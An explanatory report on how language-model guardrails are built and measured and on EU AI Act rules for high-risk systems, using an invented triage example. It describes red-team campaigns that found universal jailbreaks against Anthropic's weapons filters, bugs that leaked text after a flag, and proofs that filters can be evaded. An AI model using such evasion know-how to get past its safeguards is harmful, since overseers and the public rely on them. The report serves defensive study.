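# Residual failure rates of language-model guardrails and the legal requirements for high-risk AI systems

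## Guardrails, failure rates and high-risk AI systems

A guardrail is a filter or check that blocks, rewrites or escalates inputs, outputs or actions that break a stated policy. It works alongside a language model but is separate from the model's training. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a user. A bank might use a guardrail to keep its assistant from recommending shares, and a hospital to stop advice that contradicts its medical rules. Guardrails miss some violations of the policy and also stop some things that don't violate it.

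In the European Union, the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since 1 August 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, roughly those whose mistakes could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A company that puts a guardrail on such a system and tests it properly will usually find a failure rate above zero, and then needs to know whether it may still sell the system.

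### Filters and refusal training

Developers can also keep a model within a policy by training it to refuse. They give the model examples of requests it should decline and adjust its parameters until it declines similar ones, so the refusal comes from the same network that writes the answers. A guardrail is a separate program that checks whether the user's text or the model's draft complies with the policy, without changing the model's parameters. It is sometimes a list of rules and often another trained model.

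The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, already lists "refusal training" and "runtime prompt guardrails" as separate possible safeguards. The list concerns a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, so it has no direct bearing on high-risk systems.

Because a guardrail is separate from the model, it is fairly easy to measure. A tester can run it on drafts that experts have already sorted, count the mistakes, change a setting and run it again without changing the model. Refusal training also produces both kinds of error, but correcting them means retraining the model, which may change its behaviour elsewhere. Many products combine the two methods, so the training affects how many violations reach the guardrail.

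### An invented example: triage advice

Suppose a company sells a system to hospital emergency departments. A nurse enters a patient's symptoms and vital signs, and a language model drafts triage advice on how urgent the case is and what should happen next. An output guardrail compares each draft with the hospital's medical protocol and blocks any draft that contradicts it. The nurse then sees a notice that no draft is available and continues without one. The company is the system's provider, the legal term for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The company licenses the language model from a larger developer.

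Suppose the protocol requires an electrocardiogram within ten minutes for any adult with new chest pain. A draft that sends such a patient to the waiting room violates the protocol, and a miss occurs if the guardrail passes it. A false block occurs if the guardrail stops a sound draft, such as one that orders the electrocardiogram in unusual wording. False blocks matter too, because the nurse loses sound help, perhaps at a busy moment.

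Many guardrails score each draft on how likely it is to break the policy and block those that score above a threshold. Some acceptable drafts score higher than some that break the policy, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. A stricter threshold catches more violations but also blocks more good advice. The chosen threshold is called the guardrail's operating point, and it determines both the rate of missed violations and the rate of wrongly blocked drafts.

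### Counting the failures

In this hypothetical example, doctors review 10,000 drafts from the triage system and compare their own judgement with what the guardrail did. All the counts are invented.

| | Guardrail stops the draft | Guardrail passes the draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft contradicts the protocol | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Draft follows the protocol | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

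The miss rate is the share of violations that the guardrail lets through, here 20 of 200, or 10%. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate drafts that it stops, here 294 of 9,800, or 3%. Most of the stopped drafts (294 of 474) were legitimate because legitimate drafts are so much more common than violations. A stricter threshold might reduce the missed violations to 10 (5%) but increase the number of legitimate drafts stopped to 784 (8%).

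The violation rate is the share of all cases in which a violation remains after the guardrail has acted. Here it is 20 of 10,000, or 0.2%. Where the guardrail simply removes what it stops, this equals the share of drafts that were violations to begin with, multiplied by the miss rate:

violation rate = 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

So the violation rate depends on the model as well as on the filter. If better training halved the number of bad drafts, the violation rate would fall to 0.1% with no change in the guardrail.

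The violation rate also depends on what counts as a case, so it means little unless the unit is stated. If the 10,000 drafts concerned 2,500 patients, and each missed violation concerned a different patient, the rate per patient would be 0.8%, four times the rate per draft.

These figures do not account for the bad drafts that nurses catch. The residual failure rate is the miss rate or violation rate that remains with all planned safeguards in place. If nurses caught 12 of the 20 bad drafts, 8 would remain, and the residual violation rate would be 0.08% of drafts.

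Residual risk is the risk that remains after risk control measures. It differs from a failure rate because the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Eight bad drafts that each omit a routine note give the same failure rate as eight that each send home a patient with a heart attack, but the residual risks are very different. Article 9 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 9* page reproduces in its current form, requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable".

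### How a system becomes high-risk

The AI Act bans a few practices and places few requirements on most AI systems. Providers may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out the two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The guidelines are a consultation draft, and even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are still the most detailed account of how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the rules.

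One way an AI system can be high-risk is by having a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers particular uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services. Whether a system falls within a listed use depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. According to the European Commission, human involvement does not affect this, so the triage system would still be covered even if a nurse approved every draft. The Commission also treats several AI systems as one if they together materially influence a decision about a person, so a provider cannot avoid the classification by splitting a product into parts. This suggests that the Commission would assess the triage model and its guardrail together. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as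 those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

The other route to high-risk status is through product law. Annex I lists EU safety legislation on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Since the 2026 amendments, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A component whose failure endangers people or property also qualifies. The triage guardrail seems to fit the first description almost word for word. The European Commission expressly counts false negatives (misses) and false positives (false blocks) as failures, provided that the danger is more than theoretical.

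The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to a part of Annex I of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly, and told the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law.

Point 5(d) of Annex III explicitly lists emergency triage, although its wording is clumsy and, read literally, covers the "dispatching" of triage systems. The Commission's examples make the intention clearer. They include a system that ranks emergency department patients without any clinical assessment, and a chatbot that judges the urgency of mental health crises.

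The invented system goes further than either, because it drafts advice on the care of individual patients, which probably makes it a medical device. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), EU device law requires an independent assessor for all but the simplest class of devices, so the product route would normally apply. If it did not, the system would still fall under point 5(d), so any version of this product would almost certainly be high-risk.

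It is less clear whether a triage tool that is a medical device is high-risk by both routes at once. Osborne Clarke reads the draft guidelines as saying that it is, but they are ambiguous. They state that such devices "shall also" be high-risk under the product route, then refer to Annex III for cases where that route does not apply. The 2026 amendments partly resolve the question by requiring a provider whose system falls under both annexes to follow the conformity assessment procedure in the product legislation.

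### When the rules apply

None of the requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. If the triage system is high-risk under both annexes, its provider would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

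Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of this regulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. According to the Official Journal, where EU law is published, the Parliament took its position on 16 June, the Council decided on 29 June, and their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also gives 8 July as the date of signature. The note's date may be a mistake for 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

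If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date, the European Parliament and Council allow it to keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exception may not last long for products built on language models, because providers often replace the underlying model, and a replacement could well count as a significant change.

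### General-purpose models

The guardrails that attract most public attention are meant to stop models from helping people make biological or chemical weapons. They fall under a different part of the law from high-risk systems because developers place them on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The AI Act regulates AI systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's note. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission alone supervises it.

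High-risk duties attach to a system with an intended purpose. The triage company becomes the provider of the high-risk system, and the developer does not become one by licensing its model to the company. Any weapons filter that comes with the model doesn't help with the protocol, because a draft that sends a heart patient to the waiting room has nothing to do with weapons. We can still learn a good deal from tests of weapons filters about how well filters work in general, but whether such a filter is good enough falls under the chapter on general-purpose models.

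A general chatbot is a system as well as a model, and the European Commission would treat it as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts the exclusion. A hospital can also make a chatbot high-risk by setting it up to triage patients. This changes the chatbot's intended purpose, and the hospital takes on the duties of a provider. The original provider must then inform the hospital about the chatbot's known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that the chatbot was not to be turned into a high-risk system.

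Component suppliers have obligations too. A firm that sells the triage company a model or a guardrail must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide, so that the company can comply. The EU AI Act exempts components offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models. A company that uses a free guardrail may therefore have to measure the guardrail's error rates itself.

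### The question and the main answers

The triage company knows that its guardrail misses one violation in ten and that some bad advice will reach nurses. People disagree about whether it may put the system on the EU market. Some hold that no known failure rate is acceptable in a high-risk system, so the company must either keep the product off the market or go on repairing it. Others hold that the legal test is whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a system may fail at a known rate if the resulting harm is sufficiently unlikely or minor. Still others want a numerical limit, fixed before testing begins, that the system must meet before it goes on the market.

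## How guardrail filters are built

The triage guardrail's miss rate of one in ten is partly the result of its builders' choices, such as where to place checks and how much computing to use for each. They could change some of these choices with little downside, but changing others would be expensive, slow the system down or reduce the number of useful answers.

### One request through the system

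Suppose a nurse enters the details of a 58-year-old man with new chest pain. An input check can examine the entry before it reaches the model. It might block a request outside the product's purpose, such as one about a small child if the company sells the system only for adults.

The model then writes its draft one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an output check compares the draft with the protocol. Most chatbots display text as the model writes it, so their filters check it in chunks. Larger chunks either delay the reply or let more of it reach the user unchecked, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models. Triage drafts are short, so the company could reasonably hold each one until the check is complete.

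Many models can also act through tool calls, or commands to other software. If the triage system could order an electrocardiogram by itself, another check would have to examine the order, because an order for the wrong patient can do harm even when the written advice is correct. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors all of the model's tool use by outside customers for signs that the model is misbehaving, "with significant compute cost".

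When a check finds a problem, the simplest response is to block the draft. The system could instead rewrite it, perhaps by asking the model to try again, but the new draft might also contradict the protocol, so it needs its own check. With rewriting, the violation rate is no longer just the share of bad drafts multiplied by the miss rate, because some rewritten drafts add new violations. The system could also escalate the case to a senior doctor, if one is free.

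Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, often switches models instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when a biology filter on Claude Fable 5 fires, the system sends the request to a less capable model, Opus 5. The user can see the switch. For requests about building advanced AI models, Anthropic at first planned to weaken Fable 5's answers without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). After heavy criticism, Anthropic made the switch visible for these requests too, as Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Hidden weakening would be a particular problem in a hospital, because a nurse who doesn't know that the advice is worse has no reason to check it more carefully.

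### When the filter itself breaks

Filters can crash, time out or lose their connection, and the company must decide in advance what happens to drafts when that happens. The system can either block everything until the filter works again ("fail closed") or let everything through ("fail open").

In the triage example, 2% of drafts contradict the protocol before any filtering. If the filter were unavailable for 1% of drafts and the system failed open, the violation rate would rise from 0.2% to about 0.22%. If the system failed closed, the violation rate would fall very slightly, but the false-block rate would rise from 3% to about 4%. Failing closed seems right for this product, since nurses can triage patients without a draft. The choice would be harder for a system whose output staff needed to do their work.

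*HydroJEV* (2026) describes a filter for spotting attacks and faults in water networks. The filter never treats a failed check as a harmless result and always sends the case to a slower backup model for review.

A guardrail can fail even when its filter makes the right decision, if the surrounding software does not carry out that decision in time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that, during tests of Anthropic's weapons filters, an error sent users up to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, after the filter had flagged the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) also reports that infrastructure bugs could defeat a good filter, and it recommends testing the system end to end. A miss rate measured on the filter alone may therefore understate the finished product's miss rate.

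### The main kinds of filter

The simplest filters are fixed rules, such as lists of forbidden words or explicit conditions. The triage company could block any draft for an adult with new chest pain that does not mention an electrocardiogram. Such a rule takes almost no computation, and the hospital can see exactly what it does. But it catches only the errors its authors foresaw. This one would pass a draft recommending an electrocardiogram within the hour, although the protocol requires one within ten minutes.

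Fine-tuned classifiers are more flexible. Developers train an existing language model further on labelled examples until it can sort new text into permitted and forbidden. Llama Guard, an early and influential example introduced by researchers at Meta in 2023, checks both requests and replies. More recent examples include Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) reports average miss rates of 46% to 59% across 13 public datasets for these two and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers range from tens of millions of parameters to billions, and the larger ones generally cost more to run. They can generalise beyond the exact wording of their training examples, but nobody can predict exactly what they will miss.

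Gpt-oss-safeguard is a reasoning model that reads a written policy together with the text and works through the case before answering. If the hospital changed its protocol, the company could edit the policy without retraining the filter. Its drawback is that it must generate its reasoning token by token. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI's internal version, the Safety Reasoner, takes so much time and computing that smaller classifiers select what it assesses. It sometimes runs asynchronously, meaning the reply can be sent before it finishes. A check that finishes after the user has read the reply can flag a violation but can't prevent it.

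Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, tried to keep the benefits of reasoning while making it faster. They started from a model that writes out a harmless interpretation of a request, then a harmful one, then a comparison of the two. They trained a second model to do the equivalent work with 32 special tokens, which it processes all at once. The second model ran 19.4 times faster on single requests, with similar accuracy. It can also write an explanation on demand, which might help a company document its decisions. However, Islam and colleagues note that written reasoning does not necessarily reflect how a model reached its decision.

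The guarded model can also check its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system that prompts Claude to assess the safety of the conversation after each response. This takes little extra computation because the conversation is already in memory and the assessment is only a few tokens long. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that both missed. Because the assessment comes after the response, it is better suited to finding misuse than to stopping a bad reply.

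Probes read the guarded model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. A linear probe, the simplest type, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations at the current token, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is the function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

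However, a probe requires access to the model's internals. The triage company licenses its model and may see only its output text, in which case it can't build a probe. Even with access, the company would probably have to retrain the probe whenever the developer replaced the model.

### From a score to a decision

Most of these filters produce a score, which the system compares with a threshold. Developers often choose the threshold that catches the most violations while keeping false positives within a set limit. Sharma and colleagues tuned an input filter and an output filter together this way, trying many pairs of thresholds and keeping the pair that caught the most violations within their limits on false positives. One limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

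This method accepts whatever miss rate results. That may suit a general chatbot, where most users are harmless and false refusals annoy them. A triage company might do better to decide first how many bad drafts it can let through, then check whether nurses can tolerate the resulting false blocks.

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for requests that it would prefer to allow but blocks as a precaution. Its cybersecurity filters for Fable 5 sort requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. They block many requests in the low-risk category so that fewer high-risk ones get through.

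The margin for biology was even wider when Fable 5 launched in June 2026. The question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI. In August, Anthropic reported that an update had cut such switches by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained the filter to distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately. This can reduce both kinds of error at once, whereas simply moving the threshold would have let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says the new filter still "generally" catches harmful requests, which is much less informative than a miss rate.

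Many commercial filtering services return only a yes or no, as Faulkner and colleagues point out, so customers have to accept the seller's threshold.

### Cascades

A good classifier may be too expensive to run on everything. Many systems therefore use a cascade, in which a cheap first stage screens all the traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate second stage. If the first stage catches 99% of violations and the second catches 97% of those passed on, the cascade catches

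0.99 × 0.97 = 0.9603

or about 96%, and misses about 4%. With 2% of triage drafts in violation, that would leave a violation rate of about 0.08%.

The 97% must refer to violations that have passed the first stage. If the company had measured it on all violations, the multiplication would be valid only if the two stages made mistakes independently. But *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated security testing, warns that stages from the same model family often fail on the same inputs.

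False positive rates multiply in the same way. If the first stage flags 10% of legitimate drafts and the second wrongly blocks 1% of those, the filter blocks only 0.1% of legitimate drafts. The first stage can flag drafts on weak evidence because a wrong flag uses some extra computing but doesn't block the draft.

The first stage's misses are more serious, because the second stage never receives those cases and so cannot recover them. *WebOverlay* (2026), which describes software for detecting pop-ups on web pages, measured this loss. With a threshold that forwarded 89% of pages, the first stage kept 95% of the pop-ups. With a stricter threshold that forwarded 47%, it kept only 69%.

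*Escalate or Close* (2026) found, in a test on attacks against websites, that the share of attacks a cascade flagged depended heavily on its first filter. A fast model called Jev flagged 99% of one type of attack when it checked everything. When a first filter forwarded only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev, the cascade flagged 79% of these attacks with one language model as the filter and 19% with a much simpler one. With a set of fixed rules as the filter, it flagged 97%. But on a collection of recent attacks, the cascade with the rules flagged 73%, compared with 98% for Jev alone.

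The average cost of a cascade is roughly

cost per case = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of one check at each stage and f is the share of cases that the first stage forwards. Running Jev on ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year, so a company might reasonably decide that the saving from a cascade isn't worth the missed attacks. Where the second stage is a person, its cost tends to dominate. If 5% of cases go to a doctor, the doctors cost more than the filter as soon as one review costs more than 20 automated checks.

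### Constitutional Classifiers (2025)

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for the filters that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These filters' error rates would not apply to a triage protocol.

Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. They used a language model to generate thousands of requests and answers of both kinds, translated and paraphrased them to add variety, and trained classifiers on the results. When the policy changes, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new examples. The triage company could try the same with a hospital protocol, though doctors would need to check the examples.

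One classifier checks the user's input. Another checks the output as the model writes it. At every token, this second classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and it stops the reply if that estimate crosses the threshold.

The published results come from two versions of the system. The first was a prototype with very strict thresholds, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get past the safeguards on all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak. When the researchers instead required as much detail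 as an unguarded model gives, the most successful participant got answers to six of the ten questions across all attempts.

The researchers also replayed a tenth of the attack queries against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding an input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

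The later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which is not statistically significant. That small increase also depends on covering only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.

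In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a demonstration of its chemical-weapons filters. The 339 participants who passed at least one of its eight levels spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. Anthropic left the filters unchanged during the week, though in normal use it could change them in response to attacks.

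### Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026)

Cunningham and colleagues found more weaknesses when they retested the older design. Its input and output classifiers worked separately, so the output classifier could miss a reply that looks harmless by itself but is harmful as an answer to a particular request. The researchers replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the request. It was more accurate but needed about 50% more computation than the older pair.

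In the cascade that followed, a smaller classifier, which used about a third as much compute as the main one, screened all the traffic and escalated about 10% of it to the main classifier. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per case, the first stage averages about 0.33 units and the second 0.10, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. More than half of this improvement came from updating the main classifier, which alone gave a threefold saving.

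The first stage accounted for most of the remaining computation, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not cause a harmless reply to be flagged. They also adjusted the training so that the probe did not have to treat the harmless opening of a reply as harmful because of what came later. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching the main classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

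In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. For those cases the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a raw score that hasn't yet been converted to a probability, and higher values mean harm is more likely. Suppose the threshold is zero and the probe gives a score of 2. If the classifier gives −1.5, the combined score is 0.425 and the system blocks the reply. If the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the reply continues. A low enough classifier score can therefore outweigh a high probe score.

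Anthropic puts the added computing cost at about 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compared all four designs, taking the older pair of classifiers as the baseline for cost:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
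| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 0.05% comes from a month-long "shadow deployment", in which the final system recorded decisions on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on them. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. That slightly overstates the improvement, because the 0.38% came from a small sample and a different policy, and the researchers' own reconstruction of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, so its main advantage is lower cost.

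For the attack tests, Anthropic offered people up to $35,000 for getting answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. Language models graded the answers against checklists, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" (a term unrelated to the AI Act's categories) if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the questions. The table omits attacks that worked on five or fewer.

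People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. By the same half-detail standard, participants had found four universal jailbreaks for the older design and one for the exchange classifier. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

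The final system had the lowest rate of discoveries, about 0.005 per thousand queries, but that rate is based on a single discovery. A second would have doubled it to 0.010, slightly worse than the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade. The researchers also changed half the questions and the rewards between campaigns, so the attackers did not face quite the same task. The figure counts successful attack methods rather than individual violations that got past the filter, so it is not a miss rate.

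## If no filter is perfect: the case for prohibition and the case for continual repair

Some people would ban high-risk systems that fail at a known rate, and others would allow them as long as the provider keeps repairing them. Both groups assume that every filter lets something through, and measurements so far support this. Even Anthropic's most recent published weapons filter had one serious weakness, which testers found in about 1,700 hours of attacks. But tests of existing filters can't show that nobody will ever build a perfect one. A mathematical proof could, and it would give companies a reason to stop looking for a perfect filter and regulators a reason not to require one. In June 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a proof by one of its senior scientists that appears to settle the question.

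### A theorem about guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025; published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026) adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs.

The proof starts with an organisation whose policy, Π, divides prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones. In the ideal case, prompts can be of any length, so the set of forbidden prompts, Γ, is infinite, because someone could always add harmless text to a forbidden prompt and get a longer one that the policy still forbids.

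The next element is a checker, C, which takes a statement and a proposed proof and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. Vassilev treats every kind of guardrail as a checker, from training-data cleaning to output filters.

The statement at the centre of the proof concerns a forbidden prompt *x* and a whole number *n*:

T = "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits"

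There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, T must be true for infinitely many of them.

A search program can work through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first. It stops when the checker accepts a proof of T for some prompt, and outputs that prompt. This program is short, because the only part that changes with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and *n* is one million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. If the search succeeded, this program would output a prompt for which there is an accepted proof that no program of a million bits or less can output it. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. For large enough *n*, T is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, but the checker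 can't confirm it for any of them.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy".

Real models accept only a limited amount of text, called the context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev's second version of the theorem therefore has two cases. If at least one forbidden prompt needs a program longer than *n* bits to produce it, the search argument applies as before. If none does, T is false for every forbidden prompt, and the checker is right not to confirm it. Vassilev counts this second case as satisfying the theorem too, although the checker has missed no true statement.

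The finite version also has a more basic limit, because any finite set can in principle be written out as a list. A perfect filter for a finite context window therefore exists on paper, but it is far too large to build. Vassilev is surely right that no organisation could test every prompt that fits in a modern context window, which can hold as much text as a library shelf.

### Where the proof falls short

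The proof shows that a checker can't establish certain facts about program length, which is a different problem from deciding whether a prompt is forbidden. Earlier in the paper, Vassilev gives "x is an adversarial prompt" (one the policy forbids) as an example of a statement to be checked, but the proof uses the statement about program length instead. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

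A simple example shows the gap. Suppose a hospital's only policy is that drafts must not contain the word "morphine". Infinitely many possible drafts contain that word, so the theorem applies in full, and for infinitely many of these drafts no checker can prove that only long programs output them. A word search still catches every violation, and a filter that blocks everything would do so under any policy.

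Another problem is that the proof, read literally, uses a perfect filter to show that none exists. Its search program has to go through every forbidden prompt up to a given length, so it must tell forbidden prompts from permitted ones without error. Vassilev could avoid this by having the program search all prompts, but then the policy would play no role and the result would be Chaitin's original theorem.

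*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's work and adds the policy to the unprovable statement, which becomes "*x* complies with the policy, and every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". For large *n*, no sound proof system can establish this for any *x*. But the claim about program length is enough to make the statement unprovable, whatever the policy. Under a policy that permits everything, compliance is trivial to prove, yet the combined statement is still unprovable. So it doesn't follow that a verifier must fail to certify some compliant outputs.

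NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that "no finite set of guardrails" is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". This proof does not establish that claim, though it may well be true of guardrails for rich policies in ordinary language. Even a valid proof would be of limited use to the triage company, because it would show only that at least one forbidden item gets through. The miss rate could still be one in ten or one in a trillion.

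### Sounder limits on filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a better argument in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They require the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, which rules out a filter that blocks everything. They also assume that some puzzles take a set amount of computing to solve, however clever the solver, a common assumption in cryptography. They show that, for some language models, no prompt filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. This speed condition is realistic because companies usually want filters that cost far less to run than the models they guard.

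The proof covers only some language models. Ball and colleagues construct these models themselves and accept that they may behave in contrived ways. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum network in 2016.

They prove a related result for output filters, which holds even for filters with more computing time than the model. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the result matters mainly where harm is hard to judge from the text. Triage drafts fall in between, since a doctor can compare one with a written protocol but needs skill to do so. The results also concern filters that work from outside the model, so they leave open how well probes, which read the model's internal activations, could do.

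A theorem about AI agents that write programs shows more clearly what must be given up for safety. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who reads each program and decides whether it may run. One rule is that the program must never take a certain forbidden action, called "opening the safe". The gatekeeper must support every decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

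Under this rule, a violation is easy to confirm by running the program until it opens the safe and noting the step at which it did so. Compliance is much harder to confirm. Suppose a program works on a puzzle and opens the safe only if it finds a solution. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program of this kind could also confirm that each computation that runs forever never stops. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no procedure can do this. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The gatekeeper would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture to certify this program.

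A gatekeeper can still avoid ever admitting an unsafe program, but only by rejecting some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to write one such safe program for any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe one. The program searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety. If it finds one, it performs a forbidden action, opening a safe; otherwise it does nothing. Any certificate would therefore be false, so the rulebook can't contain one, and the program is safe but uncertified. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking code.

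Software engineers already accept this trade-off. Some operating systems run an extension to their core only if a verifier can prove it safe, which means they reject some harmless ones.

A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for the permitted time and watch, but in the worst case no method that is always right is much faster. Difficult cases were rare, however, unless someone had designed them to defeat the gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. A 32-step test cut this to 0.2%, and tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program, whatever its length.

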